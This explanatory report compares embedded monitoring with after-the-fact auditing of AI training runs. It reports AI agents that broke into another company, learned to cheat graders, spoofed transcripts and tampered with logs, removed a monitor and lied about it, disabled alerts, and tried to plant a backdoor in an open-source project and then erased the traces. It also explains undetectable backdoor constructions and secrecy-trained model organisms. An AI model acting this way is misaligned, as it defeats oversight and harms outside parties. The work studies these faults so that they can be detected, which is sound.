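# Embedded monitoring and after-the-fact auditing of large AI training runs

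## What a large training run is and the two ways of checking it

A large AI model is a file of billions of numbers called parameters, and training sets their values. A training run is one continuous job in which many chips adjust the parameters step by step over weeks or months. The company training the model, called the developer, can see the whole process, while outsiders see only the finished product and whatever the developer chooses to publish. Outsiders can check more than this in two basic ways. In embedded monitoring, an outside person or team has standing access inside the developer during training. In a post-hoc audit, outsiders examine the model, its records or an incident after the training or incident has ended.

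The choice between embedded monitoring and after-the-fact auditing became a practical one in 2026. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that in July, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test, and that in September Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic has since given company laptops and office space to six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Someone now has to decide what embedded evaluators should do that a later auditor could not.

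### One run, from plan to release

Developers of the most capable models publish little about how they train them, so a smaller, fully documented run is a better guide. The Allen Institute for AI released the data, code, training logs and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the parameters saved during the run) of its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 32-billion-parameter version took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 chips, from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished reasoning model.

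Work begins well before training starts. Staff plan the model, test ideas on small versions of it, and collect, clean and filter the training data. The Olmo team cleaned a pool of 9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and drew a mix of about 6 trillion from it. This stage leaves behind lists of data sources and filters, configuration files, the results of the small trial models, and the messages in which staff argued over the choices.

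Other models generate some of the training data. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the resources that went into Olmo 3, reports that generating synthetic data for the later stages of training took about 4.9 million chip-hours on the Frontier supercomputer. The 56-day main run took about 1.4 million chip-hours. The totals are not directly comparable because the chips differ, but a checker who watched only the main run would have missed a great deal of computing that shaped the model.

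Pretraining takes up most of a large training run's calendar time. The training program feeds the model text and repeatedly adjusts its parameters so that it gets slightly better at predicting the next token. Engineers call the remaining error the loss, and they watch for spikes and stalls as it falls. Olmo 3's first phase covered 5.5 trillion tokens in about 9.5 days on 512 chips and another 35 days on 1,024, including crashes and restarts. The team then did two parallel runs of 100 billion tokens each, on data chosen to improve mathematics, code and general knowledge. They merged the results and trained on long documents for about a day. Pretraining a frontier model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

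A loss curve is easy to keep and share, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), the report on a small Tamil-language model, describes a drop in the loss when the developers simultaneously began to lower the learning rate (the size of each adjustment), changed the data mix and lengthened the passages of text. Someone with only the curve would not know that three things had changed. Even someone with the full list of configuration changes could not tell how much each contributed without rerunning the stage from a checkpoint with one change at a time.

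Developers save checkpoints mainly so that they can resume training after a crash. A complete checkpoint holds the parameters and the optimizer state, which is the running statistics the training program needs to continue as if it had not been interrupted. Developers sometimes lose checkpoints. The makers of Agaram lost the final checkpoint of an earlier model when the machine shut itself down, and on the next run they copied the newest checkpoint to another computer about every two hours.

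Pretraining produces a base model, which the developer then refines in post-training. Supervised fine-tuning gives the model worked examples to imitate, and preference tuning gives it pairs of better and worse answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader (often a program) scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The full record of what the model wrote and did in an attempt is called a rollout. Post-training of Olmo 3 took about nine days, and the team ran each stage several times with different settings, so the post-training records also cover candidate models the team dropped.

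Staff intervene during a training run, and their interventions are perhaps the hardest part for an outsider to reconstruct. *We need 3rd party training run assessments*, a proposal from the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, gives the example of a model that learns to exploit a faulty grader. The developer can repair the grader and restart from an earlier checkpoint, or add training data meant to overwrite the habit. Each repair may be reasonable, but a long series of them acts as a selection process, and may favour a model whose written reasoning looks better while the underlying problem remains. Apollo Research therefore wants outsiders to see a log of what staff noticed and what they did about it, as well as the data.

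The developer's own staff may use the model before any customer does, and Bengio and colleagues count this internal use as a form of deployment. For a public release, the developer adds filters, tools and an interface around the model. Usage logs, transcripts of AI agents' work, test results and incident reports all date from this period. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public deployment, which is a reason to start checking before release.

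Olmo 3 is small next to what the leading companies train. The research institute Epoch AI lists Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, as the largest known run, at an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It also finds that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, and an Epoch AI researcher's estimate that a run of 10²⁷ operations would need at least 200,000 chips. The length of training runs has grown more slowly, by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense, because a developer that started later could use better chips and methods.

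A "training run" often consists of many jobs. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained separate expert models for mathematics, coding, agent work and other domains, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and then trained one unified model to reproduce what the experts could do. Spare computing capacity makes it harder to tell which jobs belong to a model. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs of GPT-4's size every month. A checker has to establish which jobs fed into the model before claiming any particular coverage, meaning the share of the relevant activity the checker examined.

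### The forms in between

Most checks by outsiders so far fit neither definition exactly. Remote live access comes closest to embedded monitoring. The checker stays outside but follows the run, for instance by testing checkpoints while training continues. The developer can run a fixed set of tests for the checker and send back the rollouts, or give the checker direct access to the checkpoints through an interface. Apollo Research considers direct access strictly more useful because the checker can change the tests as results come in.

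Periodic visits and assessments follow a calendar, whatever stage a given model has reached. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning, for a one-month assessment window.

Tests before release are more common and usually hurried. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed on five business days with OpenAI's Astra model and got four. Under the evaluators' own voluntary standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. These tests happen after most of the training, so they are late for checking how the developer trained the model, but they are early for preventing harm to users because the public doesn't have the model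 yet.

In a document review, the checker reads the developer's account of its risks and publishes a judgement on it. METR has done this for several of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025. An incident investigation starts from a known event and works backwards. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises one by METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research into the Hugging Face break-in.

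The terms for these checks are not settled. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use "audit" for any rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims based on deep access to non-public information. They recommend periodic assessments, reviews after major changes or serious incidents, and continuous automated monitoring, and they count all of these as auditing. Anyone signing a contract for an "audit" should therefore ask when it will take place.

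### Timing, place and depth

When the checker looks, where it is located and how much it may see are separate matters. The word "embedded" makes them easy to confuse, because it suggests that the checker looks early, is close to the training run and can see a lot of it.

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each had one researcher on site at OpenAI to test the system the company uses to monitor its own AI agents. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two could see internal code and documentation and talk to some of the technical staff. They were escorted and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. The evaluators called this deep access, and it was by industry standards. But it covered only one system, and nothing in those terms would have let them repeat a stage of training.

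*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) ran a stage of training for OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, from outside the developer and long after the original run. It started from a downloaded checkpoint at step 1,907,359, complete with optimizer state, and used the Allen Institute's published configuration, data files and the random seed that fixes the order of the data. The stage consisted of 23,852 updates, run on 16 chips. An examiner with these materials can change one ingredient, rerun the stage and see what difference it makes. The case is unusual because the Allen Institute chooses to publish all this and commercial developers generally do not. Still, it shows that an auditor who arrives after a run can have deeper access than a monitor who was embedded at the developer during it.

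Checking a run later can even allow a deeper inspection. Apollo Research suggests that outsiders who want to inspect training data should practise on outdated runs, where a leak would harm the developer much less, whereas the quick tests it recommends for a run in progress need no training data. Being embedded with a developer also does little to determine what evaluators can access. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that when Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, Accenture's AI business Faculty, Anthropic said it was still working out what the evaluators could access. One measure under discussion in the industry was to have the developer's employees watch the evaluators at work.

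In a fair comparison of the two methods, the monitor and the auditor would have the same number of skilled people, the same number of days, and the same access to code, data, rollouts and staff. The question would then be whether being present during the run reveals more, reveals it sooner, or deters more. Real cases are seldom so evenly matched. If six people with employee-level access find more than a team that had a model for four working days, we can't tell whether presence made the difference.

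Here, one check reveals more than another if it has a higher probability of detecting a fault that occurred. Apollo Research argues that a model covertly pursuing goals its developers do not share might show signs of this in its written reasoning halfway through post-training but no longer do so by the end. The author thinks such scheming, if it arose, would more likely than not be detectable at some point in training and much harder to find in the final model, but stresses the uncertainty and notes that nobody has yet seen this happen outside experiments. Even if the argument is right, it is a reason to examine intermediate checkpoints and rollouts, which an auditor can do after the run if the developer kept them.

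Finding a fault sooner is useful even if both methods would eventually find it. If someone had noticed a broken grader in the first days of Olmo 3's post-training, the team could have gone back to a checkpoint and lost a few days. Finding it after release means retraining a model that people already use. As runs grow longer, waiting until the end means redoing more work.

Deterrence works through the developer's staff, who may take more care, or hide more, when they know someone is watching. An audit that everybody expects has some of this effect too, so only the difference between the two methods matters. Deterrence is also hard to measure, because a monitor who deters well will find fewer faults, and a simple count of findings would make the better method look worse.

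## What a check must detect and how long the evidence lasts

A checker's chance of finding a fault depends on what traces the fault leaves and on whether they still exist when the checker looks. A model's parameters last as long as somebody stores the file. Other traces are perishable evidence, which is lost unless someone sees or saves it during the training run.

Seven faults cover most of what an outside checker might look for. Outsiders rarely know how long a developer keeps its logs, so the lifetimes in the table are judgements based on how such systems work and on the incidents of 2026.

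| Fault | Where the evidence lies | How long it lasts | In the final model? | In records? | Only by being there? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared run | Job logs, traffic between chips, power draw | Physical readings vanish at once unless a sensor stores them | No | Yes, if they cover every chip | Only for readings nobody stored |
| Changed reward or dataset | Version history, data files, the state of the tools each task relied on | Files can last for years; a temporary outage leaves a trace only in a log | Rarely | Yes for files, less often for outages | For conditions nobody logged |
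| Learned cheating on tasks | Rollouts, scores, checkpoints | Until the developer deletes them | Partly, if tests provoke it | Yes, the best source | No, but presence can stop it sooner |
| Hidden objective or backdoor | Parameters, training data, random numbers, direct edits | Parameters last; the origin of random numbers is hard to prove later | Sometimes, and provably not in some cases | Only if they cover every way in | Only if the monitor can also vouch for the random numbers |
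| Agent acting outside its test environment | The developer's network logs and servers, other organisations' systems, public websites | Each owner sets its own limit | No, though tests can show a tendency | Mostly | For activity nobody logged |
| Broken safety commitment | Dated decisions, internal test results, messages, staff memories | Documents last; memories fade | No | Mostly | For decisions nobody wrote down |
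| Unexpected jump in capability | Test scores of successive checkpoints and internal models | As long as the checkpoints exist and someone can run them | The level, but not the timing | Yes | No, but presence gives earlier warning |

### Where the traces are

An undeclared run leaves traces in the data centre but not in the model that the developer hands over, because it produced a different model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes comparing the traffic between chips with the traffic that the declared jobs should produce, and fitting sensors that record the chips' power draw. If a hidden job shares the hardware, the declared jobs may seem unusually slow, or the chips may use more power than those jobs need. An auditor can make these comparisons months later, but only if the measurements were recorded at the time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About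 AI Development* (2025) proposes checking the declared jobs themselves by rerunning parts of them in a data centre that both sides trust. Because a single unlogged cluster could hold the undeclared run, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls for compute accounting, which checks that the declared work adds up to the data centres' total capacity.

A change to a reward or dataset usually leaves good evidence. Version-control software stores each edit to the grading code, and a data file's cryptographic fingerprint stops matching if someone alters the file. A reward that changes while every file stays the same is harder to catch. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes a training task from 8 May 2026 in which an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive. OpenAI had not intended the task to be impossible, but the agent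 had no internet access. The agent kept trying, and eventually attacked Artifactory, an internal server for software packages and one of the few tools it could reach. According to OpenAI, unstable infrastructure and small configuration errors make it difficult, at the scale of its runs, to ensure that a model can solve every task in the intended way. An auditor with only the task file and the grading code would see a reasonable task. The auditor would also have to know which connections worked that day to find out what the model was learning from.

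Learned cheating shows up in the rollouts, and the OpenAI case is encouraging for auditors. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way into the system that held the original, copied it and received a positive reward, which reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI discovered this only after the incident, when it reviewed millions of rollouts from past training and testing. The review showed that cheating had become more common over the runs that contributed to the incident. In one of these runs, the more serious kinds of unauthorised messages between agents, such as those sharing data, rose sharply, but a monitor who only counted messages would have missed this because the overall rate of unauthorised messages stayed roughly constant.

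The OpenAI case shows that an audit can find cheating a model has learned, if the rollouts survive. It is weaker evidence of how often an audit would succeed, because OpenAI was examining itself and already knew what kind of behaviour to look for.

The finished model is a poorer source of evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a model that cheated in training may behave well when an auditor tests it. Even a test that catches the model cheating doesn't show which training tasks taught it to cheat. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to trace such behaviour to particular reinforcement learning runs. To do that, they would need to run all the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

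An agent that acts outside its test environment can leave traces on machines the developer does not own. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied*, three American agencies defined the term "control incident" for this kind of behavior in October 2026. The standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA use it for incidents in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise human oversight or the operator's limits on the task.

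The only detailed account of how long such traces last comes from outsiders. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts on public websites by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents were sharing answers to a web research task, apparently in a separate episode from the Hugging Face attack. One wiki keeps every edit longer than 64 characters and another keeps every edit longer than 100, so the researchers could rebuild all but a few of the deleted pages from the edit history. Whether a message survived depended partly on its length, under rules the websites had set for their own reasons. Only OpenAI had the agents' written reasoning, so the researchers had to guess at the motives behind the messages.

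Sometimes a bystander finds the evidence first. *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise. Agents running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. One agent spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into a real open-source project. After a member of the public read the code and objected, the agent rewrote the history of its submission to remove the evidence. The institute could still reconstruct the episode afterwards, but the warning depended on a member of the public happening to look at the code in time.

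Such events can be so rare that an auditor who reads only a sample is likely to miss them. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents spread over six of them, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. That is about one run in 23,500. An auditor who read a random 5% of the runs would have had roughly a one-in-four chance of picking at least one of the six.

Detecting a broken safety commitment often requires the same evidence as detecting an unexpected jump in capability, because many commitments take effect when a model reaches a certain capability level. METR's investigation of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research is an example. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of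 roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The unreleased models made it much harder to argue that the pace had barely changed apart from one step, a view that the public models alone could still support.

METR researcher Ajeya Cotra concluded from the investigation and Anthropic's safety policy that the company had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Crossing a threshold does not by itself break a promise, so to show a breach, a checker would have to establish when the developer knew it had crossed the threshold and what it did next. That evidence is in dated test results and decisions, and in conversations that perhaps nobody recorded. Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, so the public cannot fully check the reasoning.

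### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

A backdoor is a hidden rule that changes a model's output when the input carries a secret signal. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can plant one that no practical inspection of the finished model will reveal. Their example is a bank that pays a company to train a loan-approval model. The bank can test the model's accuracy on its own cases, but it cannot tell that the company has kept a key that lets it turn any refusal into an approval by slightly altering the application, for instance by changing the last digits of the amount.

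The definition involves three procedures. Honest training takes data and returns a classifier h, which labels each input +1 or −1. Dishonest training returns a classifier h̃ and a key. Activation uses the key to change an input x into a nearby input x′ such that h̃(x′) = −h̃(x). The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell h̃ from h appreciably better than by guessing. "Efficient" means the test's running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the classifier.

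One method of building a backdoor works on any classifier and defeats a tester who can only feed in inputs and read the outputs. The trainer adds a component that treats part of each input as a digital signature, a code that proves who sent a message. If the signature is valid, the component sets the output. Making a valid signature requires a secret key, so a tester without the key has practically no chance of triggering the backdoor. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to make a backdoor survive further training, by rebuilding any network so that gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting parameters, leaves it unchanged. But someone who could read the parameters might spot the signature checker, which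 this method does not hide.

Their other construction holds up against a tester who has the architecture, the training data and every parameter. It applies to a simple type of network called random Fourier features, which computes

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) ).

An honest trainer draws the numbers gᵢ at random from a normal distribution, keeps them fixed and learns only the weights wᵢ. A dishonest trainer runs the same algorithm on the same data but draws the gᵢ from a distribution with a faint periodic pattern in one secret direction. Adding the key to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. This reverses the sign of each cosine and therefore of the sum, so the classifier gives the opposite answer.

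Inspecting the parameters fails because finding the backdoor requires distinguishing the patterned numbers from ordinary random ones. This is as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and cryptographers believe that no efficient algorithm can solve these problems. The backdoor stays hidden even if the trainer hands over the random numbers it used.

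A monitor could confirm that the trainer used the agreed data and carried out every step of the agreed algorithm, yet miss a backdoor planted by tampering only with the random draws. To prevent this, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client supply the random numbers, that the trainer prove it drew them properly, or that several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them jointly. The trainer would still have to prove that it ran the rest of the algorithm correctly, which takes considerably more work than running it. The approach also assumes a standard algorithm that the client can specify in advance. The developer of a frontier model chooses its own methods and changes them along the way, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave that harder case to future work.

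The proof covers two types of network with a single hidden layer, built on random features, so it doesn't show that large language models can carry the stronger kind of backdoor. A language model adjusts its parameters over many steps of gradient descent, and whether the stronger backdoor could survive that is an open question. Goldwasser and colleagues call the construction a proof of concept. The theorem also concerns a trainer who hides something on purpose. If a model picked up an objective nobody intended, there is no particular reason to expect that objective to be hidden behind a lattice problem. Researchers have planted objectives in test models to see whether auditors can find them.

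How a backdoor was inserted also affects whether a defender can recover its trigger rule. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples, so the training program has to learn the trigger rule from those examples. A defender who has as many examples as the attacker used, each labelled as a trigger or not, can run the same program on them, give the trained model a new input and see whether the backdoor fires. This predicts whether the input is a trigger, with an error rate no higher than the larger of the backdoor's own two error rates (failing on triggers and firing on ordinary inputs). If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install the backdoor this way.

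Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was simple, the attacker's success at planting the backdoor and the defender's success at recovering it rose together, but both stayed at chance when the secret was cryptographically hard.

This result gives an auditor only limited reassurance, because the defender needs examples already labelled as triggers, perhaps from an earlier incident, and recovering a rule is a different task from noticing that one exists. The result is more useful for deciding what to record. If an auditor can rule out tampered random numbers, direct edits to the parameters and inputs optimised by an attacker, a backdoor introduced through the labels cannot have cryptographic protection.

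### A simple model of detection

The seven faults differ too much for one ranking of monitors and auditors to hold for all of them. A small calculation helps show what the ranking depends on.

Suppose that a fault leaves one trace. Let c be the live monitor's coverage, and let v be the chance that the monitor recognises the fault in what it examines. For the auditor, let r be the chance that the evidence survives until the audit, s the share of the surviving evidence that the auditor examines, and w the chance of recognising the fault there. Then

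live detection = c · v

audit detection = r · s · w

The numbers in this paragraph are illustrative. A monitor who sees 5% of the activity (c = 0.05) and recognises a fault 60% of the time (v = 0.6) has a detection probability of 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03. An auditor examines half of the surviving evidence (s = 0.5) and recognises a fault 80% of the time (w = 0.8). If the evidence has a 70% chance of surviving, the auditor's detection probability is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.28, more than nine times the monitor's. If it has a 2% chance of surviving, the auditor's probability is 0.008, and the monitor's is nearly four times as high.

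The two methods do equally well when the evidence's chance of surviving is r = cv/(sw) = 0.03/0.4 = 0.075. With these values, the auditor has the advantage whenever that chance is above 7.5%. Rollouts in long-term storage probably have a much higher chance of surviving, and evidence of an unlogged server fault probably has a lower one.

Coverage can reverse the result. A person can read only a small fraction of the rollouts, but software can scan them all, and OpenAI says it wants automated monitoring on every workload in which a model has access to tools. With c = 1 and v still at 0.6, live detection rises to 0.6, which the auditor could not match even if all the evidence survived. But if the auditor used the same software on the stored rollouts, with s = 1 and r = 0.7, audit detection would be 0.56, almost as high as live detection. Comparing a monitor who has the software with an auditor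 who doesn't would therefore mostly measure the effect of the software.

If both methods are used and their chances of success are independent, the probability that at least one finds the fault is 1 − (0.97 × 0.72), or about 0.30, which is hardly better than the audit's 0.28 alone. A monitor may achieve more by making sure that evidence survives. If someone on site gets the developer to save a perishable record, and this raises r from 0.02 to 0.7, the audit's chance of success rises by 0.272, about nine times the monitor's own chance of spotting the fault.

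### Time to discovery, deterrence and being watched

So far the model counts finding a fault today and finding it next year as equal successes. The delay mattered a great deal in OpenAI's case. Its agents first wrote a file of their own to Artifactory on 20 April 2026, left their first message there for other agents on 12 May and used the server to reach the internet on 26 May. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the break-in on 20 July, 91 days after the first file and four days after Hugging Face had announced the attack.

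The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* describes two months in which nobody realised what the agents were doing. OpenAI's own account is more awkward for the company, because it shows that staff noticed some of the activity. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that there was no need to stop it. The break-in began two weeks later. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand why the message board mattered.

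In the model's terms, c was high enough and v was too low. An embedded monitor given the same alert would have helped only by judging it differently and then getting someone with authority to act. OpenAI also says its current software for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may well be true, but it is the company's own claim about a system it expanded after learning what had happened.

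One way to account for time is to multiply each detection probability by the share of the harm that a discovery at that point would still prevent. With the illustrative values of 0.03 for live monitoring and 0.28 for the audit, the audit remains the better choice if its discoveries prevent at least 11% as much harm as live ones. The audit would probably meet that threshold for a broken grader that makes a model slightly worse at its job, but probably not for an agent that steals another company's passwords over a weekend.

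Deterrence changes how many breaches there are to find. Suppose staff would deliberately break a commitment in 20 of 100 runs if nobody checked. An audit they do not expect that detects 28% of these breaches leaves 14.4 undetected on average. A live monitor that detects only 3% leaves fewer undetected, 9.7 on average, if staff commit half as many breaches because they know it is there. These numbers are illustrative too, and the result depends almost entirely on the assumed halving.

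Deterrence can work only on people who know they are breaking a rule. It may discourage a manager from skipping a promised test, but it does not prevent someone from misconfiguring a task by accident.

The observer effect, a change in behaviour caused by knowing that one is being watched, can push in the other direction. Staff may save frank discussions for a room without the monitor, which lowers c, or write more guarded messages, which lowers v. Researchers in other fields have found that such effects vary. Bengio and colleagues' finding about tests suggests that models can react too, which is a problem for live tests on checkpoints and for an auditor's tests on the finished model. Ordinary training rollouts are less affected if neither staff nor the model expected anyone to read them, which is one advantage of using old records. That advantage shrinks once everyone knows that an auditor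 will come.

### Where the independence assumptions fail

Evidence of a serious fault is often less likely to survive than evidence of a trivial one, because whoever caused the fault, which in 2026 could be the model itself, may have a reason to remove the evidence. Multiplying r, s and w assumes that both are equally likely to survive. Greenblatt reports that the agents in the OpenAI incident tried to tamper with logs so that the test's scorer would accept their cheating. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a summary by a technology company, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed.

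OpenAI says that the agents it observed trying to falsify records of tool use never changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see, and that they were mostly trying to fool automated graders rather than people. The two accounts are compatible if the agents altered what appeared in their own transcripts while a separate log stayed intact. An auditor who had only the transcripts would be worse off than one would estimate from the model's r, because false evidence can be more damaging than missing evidence.

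Live coverage can depend on the fault in the same way. The Vanguard USA reports that an OpenAI agent removed a monitoring tool from a user's code during a programming task and then denied it, and that another agent turned off automatic security alerts. During such an episode, c falls just when coverage is most needed. METR's *Updates* (2026) concludes that developers should treat their monitoring tools as security-critical infrastructure.

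An average share s across all records can be misleading when the developer decides which part of the evidence the auditor may see. OpenAI limited METR and Redwood Research's investigation to 7–13 July. The agents had first used Artifactory in unintended ways in April, and the training that reinforced this behaviour also fell outside that week. For the question of how the behaviour arose, the investigators' s was therefore close to zero, however thoroughly they read the transcripts they had.

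The combined figure of 0.30 depends on the monitor and the auditor making unrelated mistakes. But both may use the same AI models, because there is more text than any person could read. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, told The Indian Express that the AI analysis in the investigation, which used models similar to those in the incident, was often swayed by the agents' own reasoning. He called it "very credulous". If a monitor had used the same models in July, it and the later audit would probably have missed many of the same things.

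Whether a monitor's chances of catching each fault are independent matters more when the fault is repeated. Suppose that a model cheats in 100 rollouts and that the live monitor has a 3% chance of catching each instance. If those chances are independent, the probability that it catches at least one is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. Suppose instead that there is a 60% chance that the monitor detects this kind of cheating every time, and that otherwise it never does. The probability then falls to about 60%, and reading more rollouts with the same monitor would barely raise it. A second checker who uses a different model, or who reads some of the rollouts without one, would raise it more.

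## Auditing a training run after it has finished

An auditor who arrives after a training run has to work with whatever the developer kept. Auditors usually start by settling which claims to test and obtaining the model and its checkpoints. They then test the model's behavior, examine its internals, search the training data, reconstruct events from logs, and interview staff. Finally, they state what they could not check. Researchers have tested the steps that involve the model by hiding faults in models and asking auditors to find them. METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in is the most detailed public example of the steps that involve records and people.

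### Settling the claims and getting the model

A testable claim specifies a model, a period and a behaviour, for instance that no agent in a given set of runs reached the internet in June. "The model is safe" is too vague to audit. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look beyond the company's claims and compare its conduct with its policies, the law and good industry practice. They also want auditors to choose their own measures and adjust the scope in response to what they find. If the developer sets the questions, even a skilled team can answer all of them and still miss the fault.

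What auditors suspect beforehand also affects what they find. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) varied its auditors' prior knowledge across five levels, and at the lowest they knew only that models can have hidden objectives. Auditors should therefore report what they knew when they started.

Showing why a model did something takes more evidence than showing what it did. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an Alignment Forum post about investigating suspicious behaviour, argues that a bad action does not by itself show that a model has bad aims. When researchers have investigated such cases further, they have mostly found benign explanations. To judge a model's motives, an auditor needs its written reasoning and preferably access to the model itself, to test whether it does the same thing when the circumstances change.

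An auditor needs to be able to run the model, if possible without the filters the developer puts around its products, along with at least one earlier checkpoint for comparison. Trade secrets can prevent this, but so can a sensible safety measure. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the internal model behind most of it, and cut off research access. Greenblatt reports that the investigators could not ask that model any questions. An audit contract should specify how the auditor can run a model after the developer has cut off access to it.

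### An objective hidden on purpose

In a behavioural test, an auditor gives the model questions and tasks and reads its responses. These tests need little access to the model, but they miss a behaviour if the model conceals it or the auditor never tries a situation that brings it out. To study this problem, Marks and colleagues built a model with a secret objective and had four teams investigate it without telling them the objective (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, March 2025). The model had learned to write whatever reward models overrate, whether or not this helped the user. Reward models are programs that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning in place of human judges.

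In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from an openly available one, following the same three stages. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as rating answers higher when they recommend films or include numbers with unnecessary decimal places. They then trained it to give answers that exploited all but five of these biases. The model exploited those five as well, which suggests that it had learned a general objective and not just how to exploit particular biases.

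In the third stage, an AI system interrogated the model, and the researchers trained the model to prefer answers that kept the secret. One of the invented biases made secrecy part of the objective, because the documents said that reward models give extremely low scores to any answer admitting that flaws in training might affect a model's behaviour.

Three of the four teams found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026). Marks and colleagues also measured how often particular techniques worked. Having the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples, and having it continue a text that described "the assistant" in the third person did so in 11.4%. If the samples are independent, an auditor needs about 25 samples with the second technique, or about 250 with the first, for a 95% chance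 of at least one revealing answer. Either number is easy to produce, but someone has to recognise the revealing answer among the others.

Marks and colleagues also examined the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates activations into patterns a person can try to label. They had trained the autoencoder on the invented documents, so an outsider with only chat access could not have done the same.

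The low-effort techniques worked less well in the replication. After the secrecy training, Sheshadri and colleagues learned almost nothing from either kind of sampling. A ready-made sparse autoencoder did better, because one of its patterns became active both when the model exploited a bias and when it read the invented documents. But the pattern also responded to chemistry and machine-learning terms, and the researchers who spotted it already knew the secret. They are unsure whether it would have helped a team that did not. The two models had the same objective, yet the techniques worked on one and failed on the other, so the success of three teams out of four is a poor guide to how often an audit would succeed on a different model.

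### Fifty-six more models

AuditBench tests whether auditing techniques work across many models. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of one open model, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Each behaviour appears in four models because the researchers combined two ways of teaching it with two ways of training the model not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

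| Tools the agent had | Runs in which it identified the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus continuing plain text, with a helper model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus forcing the first words of a reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus summaries of tests by Petri, an automated auditing agent | 30.9% |
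| Chat, plus altering the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

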